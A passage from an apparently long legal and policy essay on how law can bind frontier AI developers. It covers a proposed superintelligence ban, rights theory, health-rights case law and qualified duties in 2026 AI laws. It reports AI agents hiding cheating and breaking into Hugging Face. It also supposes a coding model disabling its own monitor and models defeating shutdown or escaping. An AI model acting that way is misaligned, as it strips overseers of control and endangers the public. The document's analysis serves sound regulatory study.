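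The bill combines a permanent ban with rules that allow development to resume. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a pause in development would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Companies would later need a charter, a form of federal licence. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release.

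| Provision | What it forbids | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Developing or deploying it | Never, unless Congress changes the law |
| Pause | Developing advanced AI systems | When the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Charter | Building or selling advanced AI without one | For each company, when the department grants it a charter |
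| Approval | Deploying an advanced system to the public without it | For each system, when the department approves it |

The argument from refraining applies to all four provisions, since a company can obey each one by not building or selling the systems it covers. The burden-of-proof argument mainly supports the charter and approval provisions, because under these a company could earn permission by making its case. The permanent ban gives developers no such chance, so it is stricter than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, although a later Congress could repeal it if scientists and the public came to agree.

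Under the pause, even a developer with excellent evidence of safety would have to wait until the department had its staff and rules. Congress would have to fund the department, and a president who opposed it could leave its posts empty. Sanders's earlier bill of March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would similarly halt construction until Congress passed legislation protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Such conditions pressure legislators as well as companies, but they are hard to defend as a test of whether a particular model is safe.

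A person who broke the rules, or tried to get round them, could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Fuller's concern for individuals therefore applies to this bill, because an engineer can refuse to work on a forbidden project only if she can tell that it is forbidden.

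#### Defining the ban by the capability

The bill defines superintelligence by what it can do because, unlike an explosive, it has no agreed composition that a law could describe. Developers may not know whether a system exceeds people in most domains until they have built and tested it. If it does, they have already broken the law, and if the sponsors are right about the danger, it may be too late to protect anyone.

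Drafters have not settled on one definition either. According to Congress Docket's summary, an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, included the capacity for long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence and set its threshold for advanced systems at 10²⁶ operations.

The Sanders–Casar bill deals with part of this problem by acting earlier. The limit of 10²⁵ operations is easy to apply because a developer can calculate roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. The department would also see development plans in advance. The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include a system's ability to deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modify its own functions.

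It is less clear whether the bill would ban a model with one of these characteristics. Roll Call reports that it would, while Stan describes a model's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating, so a ban on any model able to deceive people could well cover models already in use. If deception is only a warning sign, the department would have to decide how much of it to tolerate.

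Developers can therefore see clearly what the computing limit forbids, but the limit is a rough guide to danger. The definition of superintelligence describes the danger much better, but a developer may learn only afterwards that its system meets that definition. Criminal penalties are easier to justify for exceeding the computing limit or building without a charter than for failing to foresee what a system would be able to do.

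#### Other objections and the bill's prospects

Some critics reject the bill's aim as well as its drafting. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports technology-policy analyst Daniel Castro's view that calls for such bans rest on speculation about systems that do not exist and may never exist. Supporters can reply that banning something that does not exist takes no product away from anyone, and that a ban that came after the first superintelligence might be useless. This is a fair defence of the permanent ban, but it doesn't justify the pause, which would stop companies from developing the kinds of systems they already know how to build.

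Others object that a pause in one country would let rivals go ahead. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and Sanders points to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan reached with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' fears, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. But several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, the Los Angeles Times reports.

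As of early October 2026, neither chamber had passed the bill. The sponsors want it to be a top priority if Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Any bill the present Congress has not passed lapses when it ends in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs. Even a Democratic Congress would need President Donald Trump's agreement or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

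## Rights to what cannot yet be provided, and the example of health

Laws that restrain AI developers exist to protect other people, and those people may have a right to the protection. If they do, the case for acting soon is stronger, because a government needs a better reason to override a right than to drop a policy. But nobody can yet show that a frontier model will stay under control, so it is unclear how anyone could have a right to that assurance. Philosophers and courts have faced the same problem with rights to food, housing and medical care, which many governments could not supply when they promised them.

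### Whether a right can exist before anyone can honour it

The British political philosopher Maurice Cranston argued in "Human Rights, Real and Supposed" (1967) that a human right must be practicable, as well as universal and of paramount importance. He thought it absurd to call paid holidays a right, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, because most of the world's governments had no means of providing them to everyone. Rights to life and liberty passed his test because, in his view, governments could secure them largely by leaving people alone.

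Cranston underestimated what those older rights cost, since protecting people from murder requires police and courts. His test is still useful for AI because the result depends on how we describe the right. A right to frontier models that are certain not to escape fails today, but a right not to be exposed to models that their developers cannot control passes, because every developer can refrain from releasing such a model.

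Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, was more sympathetic to rights that nobody can yet honour. In "The Nature and Value of Rights" (1970), he described a right as a valid claim to something and against someone. A hungry child in a country with no food to distribute has a claim to food, but perhaps not against any particular person. Feinberg said that people who call this claim a "right" use the word in a "manifesto sense". He thought it fair to use the word this way to insist that governments let the need guide policy now and treat it as a possible right later.

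Onora O'Neill, another British philosopher, put more weight on the lack of anyone with a duty to provide what a right promises. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), she argued that everyone has a duty not to assault others, so a victim can say who wronged them even in a country without working courts, but a hungry person can't do so until some institution has given somebody the job of supplying food. She worried that talk of rights without such an institution offers poor people very little.

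Her demand is easier to meet for AI than for food, because we usually know which company built a model, but it is harder to meet when the right is to a certain level of protection. Suppose 200 frontier models are in use and each has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about one in 5,000. If people have a right to a total risk below one in 100,000, they are not getting that protection, yet no single developer has caused the excess. Someone would have to divide the permitted risk among the companies, and only governments have the authority to do that.

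In "Elements of a Theory of Human Rights" (2004), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people can have a right that cannot yet be fully achieved. If rights had to be fully achievable, he reasoned, even the right to life would disappear, since no government can prevent every murder. He thought an unachieved right gives people reason to work for the changes that would make it achievable.

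Sen's example supports less than it may seem to. Cruft's *In What Sense Should Respect for Human Rights Be Attainable?* answers a similar argument by the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, who describes human rights as ideals that are partly out of reach. Cruft compares them with good parenthood. At any given moment an ordinary adult can do what a good parent would do, although nobody does so for twenty years without a lapse. A right can therefore pass a feasibility test even if lapses are predictable. Cruft discusses the philosopher James Nickel's test, which requires that a human right can be implemented successfully in an ample majority of countries today.

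Murder is like parenthood in this respect, because governments can prevent most murders but fail to prevent some. By contrast, no developer can provably control even one frontier model, so a right to such control would fail Nickel's test in every country. Sen can still reply that research might change this, but the right would then be a goal to work towards.

In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) separates hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from soft ones, such as economic or political arrangements, which people can change over time. A hard constraint cancels a duty, while a soft one makes success less likely and may leave people with a "dynamic duty" to increase their ability to do what they cannot do yet. For example, a country without doctors cannot treat its sick this year, but it can open a medical school.

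If research can supply the missing alignment methods, their absence looks like a soft constraint, so developers and governments may have a duty to pay for that research. If it turned out to be impossible in principle to reliably control a far more capable system, the duty to do so would lapse, and the case for never building such a system would become much stronger.

Gilabert also thinks people can have a duty to try even when they are very unlikely to succeed. In his example, a murderer will kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. The father should draw a card despite the odds. This reasoning supports research with a small chance of success. It does not support releasing a model in the hope that it will turn out to be safe, because the developer can keep the model off the market, while the father has no other way to save his son.

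### How the law on health deals with scarcity

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, recognises everyone's right to the "highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". The word "attainable" keeps the treaty from promising what medicine cannot do. The UN committee that monitors the treaty explained in General Comment 14 (2000) that the right is not a right to be healthy, since no government can guarantee good health.

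*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) points out that what is attainable varies with time and place. A very poor country may owe its citizens a fairly low standard of treatment. If a cheap AI system then makes it possible to screen people for eye disease without a specialist, the country may owe them that screening too, even though the wording of the treaty has not changed.

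Article 2(1) of the Covenant requires each state to take steps, to the maximum of its available resources, towards achieving the rights in full. Lawyers call this gradual approach progressive realisation. States could easily use it as an excuse for doing nothing, so the committee listed their immediate obligations in General Comment 3 (1990). They must start within a reasonably short time, take deliberate and concrete steps towards the goal, and avoid discrimination. A state that deliberately moves backwards, for example by closing clinics, needs a strong justification.

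The committee also described a minimum core, the part of each right that a state must provide first. It presumes that a state is in breach if many of its people lack essential food or basic health care. Under General Comment 3, the state can rebut this presumption by showing that it made every effort to use the resources it had. General Comment 14 is stricter, because it lists core duties, such as providing essential medicines and adopting a national health plan, and allows no excuse for failing to perform them. A government that has lost most of its revenue in a civil war might be unable to buy the medicines, so the committee came close to requiring the impossible. Its comments influence courts but do not bind them.

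### Three cases from South Africa

South Africa's Constitution of 1996 uses similar language. It gives everyone a right of access to health care and housing, and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise these rights progressively. The Constitutional Court soon had to decide what this meant for people who needed help immediately.

In *Soobramoney* (1997), an unemployed man with diabetes, heart disease and failed kidneys asked a state hospital in Durban for regular dialysis. The hospital had too few machines, so it gave priority to patients whom dialysis could cure. It accepted people with permanent kidney failure only if they were fit for a transplant, which his heart disease ruled out. He relied on a clause forbidding hospitals to refuse emergency treatment. The court ruled against him, and he died soon afterwards. The judges held that the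 clause covered sudden emergencies, not continuing treatment for a chronic illness, and that the hospital had applied rational guidelines fairly. Treating everyone in his condition would have taken money from other patients' care.

*Grootboom* (2000) involved about 900 people, more than half of them children, who had left a crowded settlement near Cape Town and put up shacks on private land. The authorities evicted them and bulldozed the shacks. They ended up on a sports field under plastic sheets. The state had a large programme for building permanent houses but offered nothing in the meantime to people without shelter. The court held that this omission made the programme unreasonable, and therefore unconstitutional. It did not order a house for each family, and it declined to define a minimum core, partly because it lacked the information to do so. Irene Grootboom died in 2008 without having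 received a permanent home.

The state lost more heavily in *Treatment Action Campaign* (2002). A single dose of the drug nevirapine for mother and baby greatly reduced the chance that a woman with HIV would infect her child at birth. The manufacturer had offered to supply the drug free for five years, but the government confined it to two pilot sites in each province while it studied how to run a full programme. Doctors at other public hospitals could not prescribe it. The court ordered the government to lift the restriction, reasoning that many hospitals already had the staff to give the drug, so waiting for a better programme was unreasonable. The court again refused to enforce a minimum core, this time because the state could not give everyone even a core service immediately.

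In all three cases, the judges asked what the state could have done with the resources it had. This test never requires the impossible, but it gives a person in need much less than a right to treatment. To apply it, a court must also be able to tell what was possible, which was easy with a free drug and would be much harder with an untried method of controlling AI.

### Sweden's goal of no road deaths

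Public-health officials sometimes choose a goal because it is out of reach. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Under the policy, road designers should expect drivers to make mistakes and arrange traffic so that those mistakes do not kill anyone, for example by limiting speeds to 30 kilometres an hour where cars mix with pedestrians. When a driver causes a crash, designers and officials share responsibility for it.

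Critics called the goal irrational. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that a country that tried to eliminate road deaths might spend so much that it became poorer, and that this poverty could kill more people than the roads had. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and his colleagues defended the goal. They argued that even a goal people cannot reach is useful if it guides and motivates them, which it can do if they can get closer to it and can tell whether they are doing so.

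Elvik's objection is not decisive, because Sweden did not spend without limit. It built roundabouts, installed speed cameras and put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads to prevent head-on crashes. Officials chose these measures with the goal in mind, but built only as many as ordinary budgets could afford.

Road deaths in Sweden fell by about 58%, from 541 in 1997 to 229 in 2023, but this does not show that the goal caused the improvement. Deaths had already fallen by about 30% in the seven years before the policy began, and they fell by about 55% between 1997 and 2023 in Great Britain, where the government set no national goal of zero. Sweden's progress was slow at first, with 471 deaths in 2007 against an interim target of no more than 270. Since 2010 Sweden has also left suicides out of its figures, which slightly exaggerates the decline.

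When Sweden missed its interim target, officials set a new one, without having to fine anybody or pretend that the country had met the old one. A legislature could adopt zero escapes as a goal for AI in the same way, and so avoid Fuller's objection to punishing people for what they cannot help. But Swedish officials could measure their progress by counting deaths every year. Catastrophic escapes would be too rare for this, so a regulator would have to track smaller failures, such as models getting past monitoring, and hope that these indicate the larger danger.

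### Who would hold a right against dangerous AI, and who would owe the duty

Everyone an escaped model could harm would hold the right, including people who never use AI. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, argue that it should be a negative right, a right against interference, such as the right not to be killed. They see the state as the natural provider of positive rights such as health care, and they see no reason why every AI system should have to supply a pension, but they think every AI system should avoid killing people or destroying their property. Governments that disagree about much else already forbid both, so they might agree on a treaty.

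Even a negative right allows some risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky want AI systems to reject plans whose chance of violating a right exceeds an extremely low threshold, because a system that tolerated no risk could never act. They calculate that American society accepts about one death a year for every 7,400 road vehicles, and suggest that some advanced AI systems could be far safer.

Bajgar and Horenovsky would also train systems with penalties large enough to outweigh anything a system could gain from a violation. Suppose a system can earn at most 100 points from its task and its designers will tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. With a penalty of 100 million points, any riskier plan would lose points on average. When a system is unsure, it should choose an option that people have already approved, ask for help or, where that is safe, do nothing. All this depends on the system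 estimating the risk accurately and still acting to avoid the penalty in situations its training did not cover. They acknowledge that much of this work remains.

The developer has the moral duty, since it chooses whether to build and release the model, but international law mainly binds states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) explains that human rights treaties do not yet bind companies directly. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to avoid causing harm, but create no legal duty. But states must protect people's lives from harm by others, and Druzin and colleagues argue that this obliges them to regulate AI.

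Their best support comes from the European Court of Human Rights. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court held that the state had violated the right to life. A state that allows a dangerous activity must regulate its licensing, operation and supervision, and must require its operators to take practical measures to protect the public.

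The tip was a known danger, and a gas extraction system was a known and affordable remedy. A catastrophic escape by an AI has no precedent, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Druzin and colleagues answer that the duty can apply even when a threat is neither certain nor imminent. They cite a UN committee's General Comment 36 (2019), which extends the state's duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, and a case in which the committee considered the danger from sea levels 10 to 15 years ahead. These are reasonable grounds for extending the duty to AI, but they do not establish how strict the rules should be, and the European court usually lets each state choose its own means.

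This duty would be hard to enforce in the United States, where several leading developers are based. The country has ratified the treaty that protects the right to life, but on terms that prevent people from suing under it in American courts. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court also held that the Constitution does not generally require a state to protect people from private violence. Americans will therefore mostly have to get this protection from legislators.

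### What a government would owe now, and what could come later

A government that accepted the duty could follow the approach that General Comment 3 sets out for health. It would immediately owe a plan and some concrete steps, such as licensing or supervising frontier developers and requiring the tests that already exist. *Grootboom* suggests that long-term work is insufficient if it leaves out people in immediate danger. A government that paid for ten years of alignment research but had no plan for an AI escaping next month would have a similar gap. Refusing to require a safeguard that was cheap and ready would be hard to defend, for the same reason that the South African government lost the nevirapine case.

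A government could not honestly promise that every frontier model in use is under control, because it has no means of checking. It could promise to permit only models whose risk can be shown to be acceptable. Druzin and colleagues come close to this position when they write that states must ask whether continuing AI programmes are compatible with the right to life if developers cannot design AI to respect it. They also want developers to have to prove safety before release, but concede that international law does not yet clearly support this. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in this way in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

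The law would require more of developers as methods improved. If researchers developed a reliable scan for hidden goals, a developer that released a model without using it would fall below the highest attainable standard, even if the statute had not changed. A legislature could cover this with a general phrase or set dates for tightening the rules. It would also need something like the rule against moving backwards, so that a company under commercial pressure could not drop a test it had run for years.

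### When the party that pleads inability created the risk

The comparison with health fails in an important way because the hospital in Durban had not caused Mr Soobramoney's kidneys to fail. If it had closed, he and everyone else on its list would still have needed dialysis. A developer that says it cannot control its model, by contrast, created the danger by building the model. If the developer stops in time, the danger from that model disappears.

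The "highest attainable standard" means something different for AI safety than for health care. In a poor province, the highest attainable standard of kidney care may be low however hard everyone tries, but complete protection from an unbuilt AI model is available today, as long as nobody builds it. A developer therefore can't rely on progressive realisation in the way a health ministry can. It would be asking the public to bear a risk now in return for a promise to reduce it later, when it could avoid imposing the risk at all.

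In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had failed to protect several people killed by mudslides in a mountain town. But it also said that judges should not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and it gave this concern more weight for natural disasters, which are beyond human control, than for dangerous human activities. AI development clearly belongs with the dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that developers who proceed despite a grave risk they can't predict should bear more responsibility for the results.

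A developer can reasonably reply that its model would save lives, so stopping also leaves people without help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that people may have a right to a technology, such as a drug during an epidemic, when they need it to secure another right. They doubt that AI is yet necessary in this way for most purposes, but think this could change. If a frontier model became the only means of treating a common disease, a government would have to weigh the patients' right to treatment against everyone's right not to be endangered. That choice would be hard, and the developer's inability to control its model would count against release.

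The developer can also argue that the risk is too small to violate anyone's rights. Drivers create a risk to pedestrians every day, and we don't think each journey wrongs them. This argument would succeed if the developer could show that its risk was below a reasonable threshold. At present it cannot measure the risk, so the dispute is again about who should bear the burden of proof. The developer has a weak case for making the public bear the uncertainty, because it created the danger.

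Scarcity remains a good excuse for governments that did not permit the risk and cannot remove it. A small country with no frontier developer has little power over a model trained abroad, and no country can recall weights that a company has already published. Such a government is in a similar position to a health ministry facing an epidemic. It can protect its hospitals and power stations, train people to respond to an attack, and press other states for a treaty. It would owe its citizens more of this as its resources grew.

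## Qualified duties: reasonable care, state of the art and best possible effort

Most governments that have passed laws on frontier AI bind developers now, but only to do what someone can already do. This is a middle course between waiting for better methods and banning models until those methods arrive. Some of these laws list steps any developer can take. Others use qualified duties, which limit what the law requires with words such as "reasonable", "practicable" or "state of the art".

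A developer that misses the required result breaches an absolute duty however hard it tried, but it breaches a qualified duty only if it did less than the qualifier requires. Fuller's objection to punishing people for what they cannot help therefore has little force against qualified duties, which do not usually amount to hidden bans. Like the right to the highest attainable standard of health, a qualified duty can also become stricter without any change in its wording. But the public bears whatever danger remains after a developer has met its duty, and some qualifiers leave much more danger than others.

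### What the qualifiers require

*Reasonable care*, the ordinary standard of negligence law in Britain and the United States, would require a developer to do what a sensible company would do in its place. Courts weigh many things, but the American judge Learned Hand offered a simple formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. If a $10,000 precaution removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of $5 million in damage, it prevents an expected $50,000 of harm, and a company that leaves it out is negligent under this formula.

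*State of the art* means different things in different documents. In ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, it means generally accepted good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it means the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A developer that copied its competitors' safeguards might meet the medical definition but not the AI one.

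The standard of *best available techniques* comes from pollution law. Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, a technique is available if it is mature enough for the industry to use on viable technical and economic terms. A factory may have to install a filter that only foreign competitors use. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not ignore a safeguard just because it was new to the company, but a method that had worked only once, in a laboratory, would not count as available.

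*So far as is reasonably practicable* is the main qualifier in British safety law, and its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. A statute required the Board, which owned the mine, to keep the road secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine. The Court of Appeal ruled for the miner's widow because the Board had not shown that the cost was excessive for the road where he died.

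Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a precaution whose burden somewhat outweighs the risk is still compulsory. British law has no fixed ratio, but evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station suggested about 2 to 1 for low risks to the public and up to 10 to 1 for high ones.

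These qualifiers are listed roughly from least to most demanding. The order is inexact because two depend mainly on what technology exists and the other two mainly on what it costs.

International lawyers use the phrase "best possible efforts", which sounds stricter than any of these. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state must make such efforts to ensure that the companies it sponsors to mine the seabed obey the rules, but does not have to guarantee that they will. The phrase gives little indication of how much a state must spend.

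Some qualified duties do not excuse an operator who is unable to meet them. A German nuclear statute required precautions in line with "the state of science and technology". In its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted this to mean that an operator had to take every precaution considered necessary under the latest science. If engineers could not yet build one of them, the authorities had to refuse the licence, so the duty acted as a prohibition until the precaution could be built.

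### One release under four qualifiers

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that writes and runs code for businesses. In tests, the model occasionally switches off the software that monitors it. The developer has failed to train this out, and nobody else knows how to. Suppose also, unrealistically, that everyone agrees on the figures. Without safeguards, the model would cause an expected $100 million of harm a year. The developer could add four safeguards, one on top of another.

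| Safeguard | Cost per year | Further harm prevented per year | Who already uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks dangerous commands | $10 million | $60 million | Every large developer |
| A second monitoring program on a separate computer | $30 million | $20 million | Two leading competitors |
| An engineer's approval for each risky action | $50 million | $10 million | No developer at this scale |
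| Running the model only on sealed machines | $2 billion | $9 million | No developer |

Under Hand's formula, reasonable care requires only the filter, because each of the other safeguards costs more than the harm it prevents. That leaves the public with an expected $40 million of harm a year. "State of the art" also requires only the filter if it means accepted practice, but if it means the forefront of the field, the developer must add the second monitor, which reduces the remaining harm to $20 million. "Best available techniques" would probably require the second monitor too, since two companies already use it in commercial products.

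If the law requires whatever is reasonably practicable, the developer may also have to pay for the engineers. They cost five times the harm they prevent, but a court might not consider that grossly disproportionate when the risk is high. With the engineers in place, $10 million of harm would remain. Sealed machines would cost more than 200 times the harm they prevent, so no court applying this test would require them.

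The developer may release the model under all four qualifiers, even though it cannot fix the weakness. This seems acceptable if the harm is limited to damaged files and interrupted services that the developer can pay for, but much less clearly so if the harm includes a small chance of a catastrophe.

The result also depends heavily on the estimates. If the model were more dangerous, so that sealed machines prevented $900 million of expected harm instead of $9 million, they would cost only about twice as much as the harm they prevented. The British test might then require them, which would end most of the model's commercial use. Nobody can say with confidence which figure is closer for loss of control. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to prove carelessness, so this uncertainty helps the developer. In *Edwards*, the owner had to prove that the precaution was not reasonably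 practicable, and Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 puts the same burden on employers. For AI, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than whether the law says "reasonable" or "practicable".

### Three rules that lawmakers softened

Drafters have several times begun with a strict rule for AI and added a qualifier when critics objected that nobody could comply.

Article 10 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Industry groups correctly objected that no large data set is free of errors. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of pictures that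 researchers had long used to test image recognition. The EU's member states wanted more technically feasible requirements. The final Act requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose.

The public lost little from the change, because no provider could have obeyed the original rule. Regulators will still have to decide how many errors a provider could have removed, and they could reasonably expect more checking for a hiring tool than for a less important one.

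Under draft measures that China's internet regulator published in April 2023, content produced by generative AI "should be true and accurate" (in translation). Chinese companies and legal scholars objected that a language model produces likely sequences of words and that no provider could guarantee their truth. The government also wanted a competitive AI industry. The final measures, published that July, replaced this outcome standard with a duty to make an effort, requiring providers to take "effective measures" to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their services generate. The final measures still flatly forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, although providers cannot guarantee that a model will never produce it.

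California's SB 1047 originally required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. The duty was never absolute, since the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. Anthropic asked for several amendments in July 2024, and other companies and researchers pressed for changes too. They wanted the bill to focus on companies that caused a disaster, and worried that officials might penalise developers over guesses about harm that had not happened. In August, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to "take reasonable care".

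Courts have long experience of deciding what reasonable care means, but they have never decided how much assurance is reasonable for a frontier model. People who suffer physical injury can usually already sue over a lack of reasonable care, however, so the amended duty would have added less to existing law than the original. The governor still vetoed the bill. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he now proposes federal safety standards that independent bodies would verify, with fines for companies that violate them.

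### Laws and bills in late 2026

The table shows how the main laws and proposals stood at the start of December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Result or conduct? | What excuses a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable general-purpose models | In force | Mostly conduct | The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. |
| California SB 53 | In force | Conduct | It took the required steps, even if danger remains. |
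| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Conduct | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Conduct, with outside audits | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Conduct, plus emergency orders | It pays no penalty merely for missing the safety level, but must obey an order. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Result: the ability to shut a model down | It corrected a technical defect within 30 days. |
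| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | Conduct, plus court orders | A judge may halt a model only if it poses a severe, near-term risk. |

#### The enacted laws

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how far they must reduce the risks. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, is more exact. Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to a conditional prohibition, except that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to apply them. The Commission can challenge a company's judgement and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide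 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring a demanding plan, while a competitor complies by following a weak one. This gives companies a reason to promise less, though public attention to the plans may lead them to promise more.

The New York legislature first passed a bill that would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, and the final version of March 2026 dropped the ban. It kept duties to publish a safety plan and to report serious incidents, within 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days. Illinois requires similar disclosures and, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great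 American AI Act* (2026), is the only one of the three states to require third-party audits. An auditor can discover that a company is not following its plan, which someone who only reads the plan usually cannot.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, summed up the political case for the middle course when he called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one that "can actually pass this Congress" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

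Unlike state laws, the bill defines an acceptable level of safety. A developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore be more dangerous than a less useful one and still be acceptable. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for setting "one public standard".

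But the bill would penalise a developer for refusing access, missing reports or misleading the government, not simply for falling below the standard. The government would, however, have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. When a weakness has no technical fix, the only adequate remedy may be to restrict or withdraw the model, so the verifier has good reason to recommend this. The developer could refuse without automatically facing a penalty, although the Commerce Department's rules could make some remedies compulsory.

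The bill is much stricter in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed a present or impending catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer could correct the problem. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer could therefore keep a model of unknown danger on the market, whereas under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the developer would need approval first.

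Some of the bill's sponsors have since sought stricter requirements. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Subramanyam sought new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan began to rework the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Under her new outline, stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

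*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear whether developers would face penalties for missing the safety level itself.

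#### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Ted Lieu, comes closest to an absolute duty. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. A company that lost this ability could pay up to $2 million a day. The bill excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, but this does not help a company that does not know how to correct it. The department would consider good-faith efforts only when setting the size of the penalty. A company that found its model sometimes defeated shutdown commands, and could not fix this within 30 days, would probably have to take the model out of use.

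Lieu's bill is easier to defend than a general duty to prevent escape, because a developer can build and test shutdown equipment before release. The bill also sensibly limits the department's emergency power to ordering action proportionate to an incident. When the department writes the rules, it must consider whether shutdown measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

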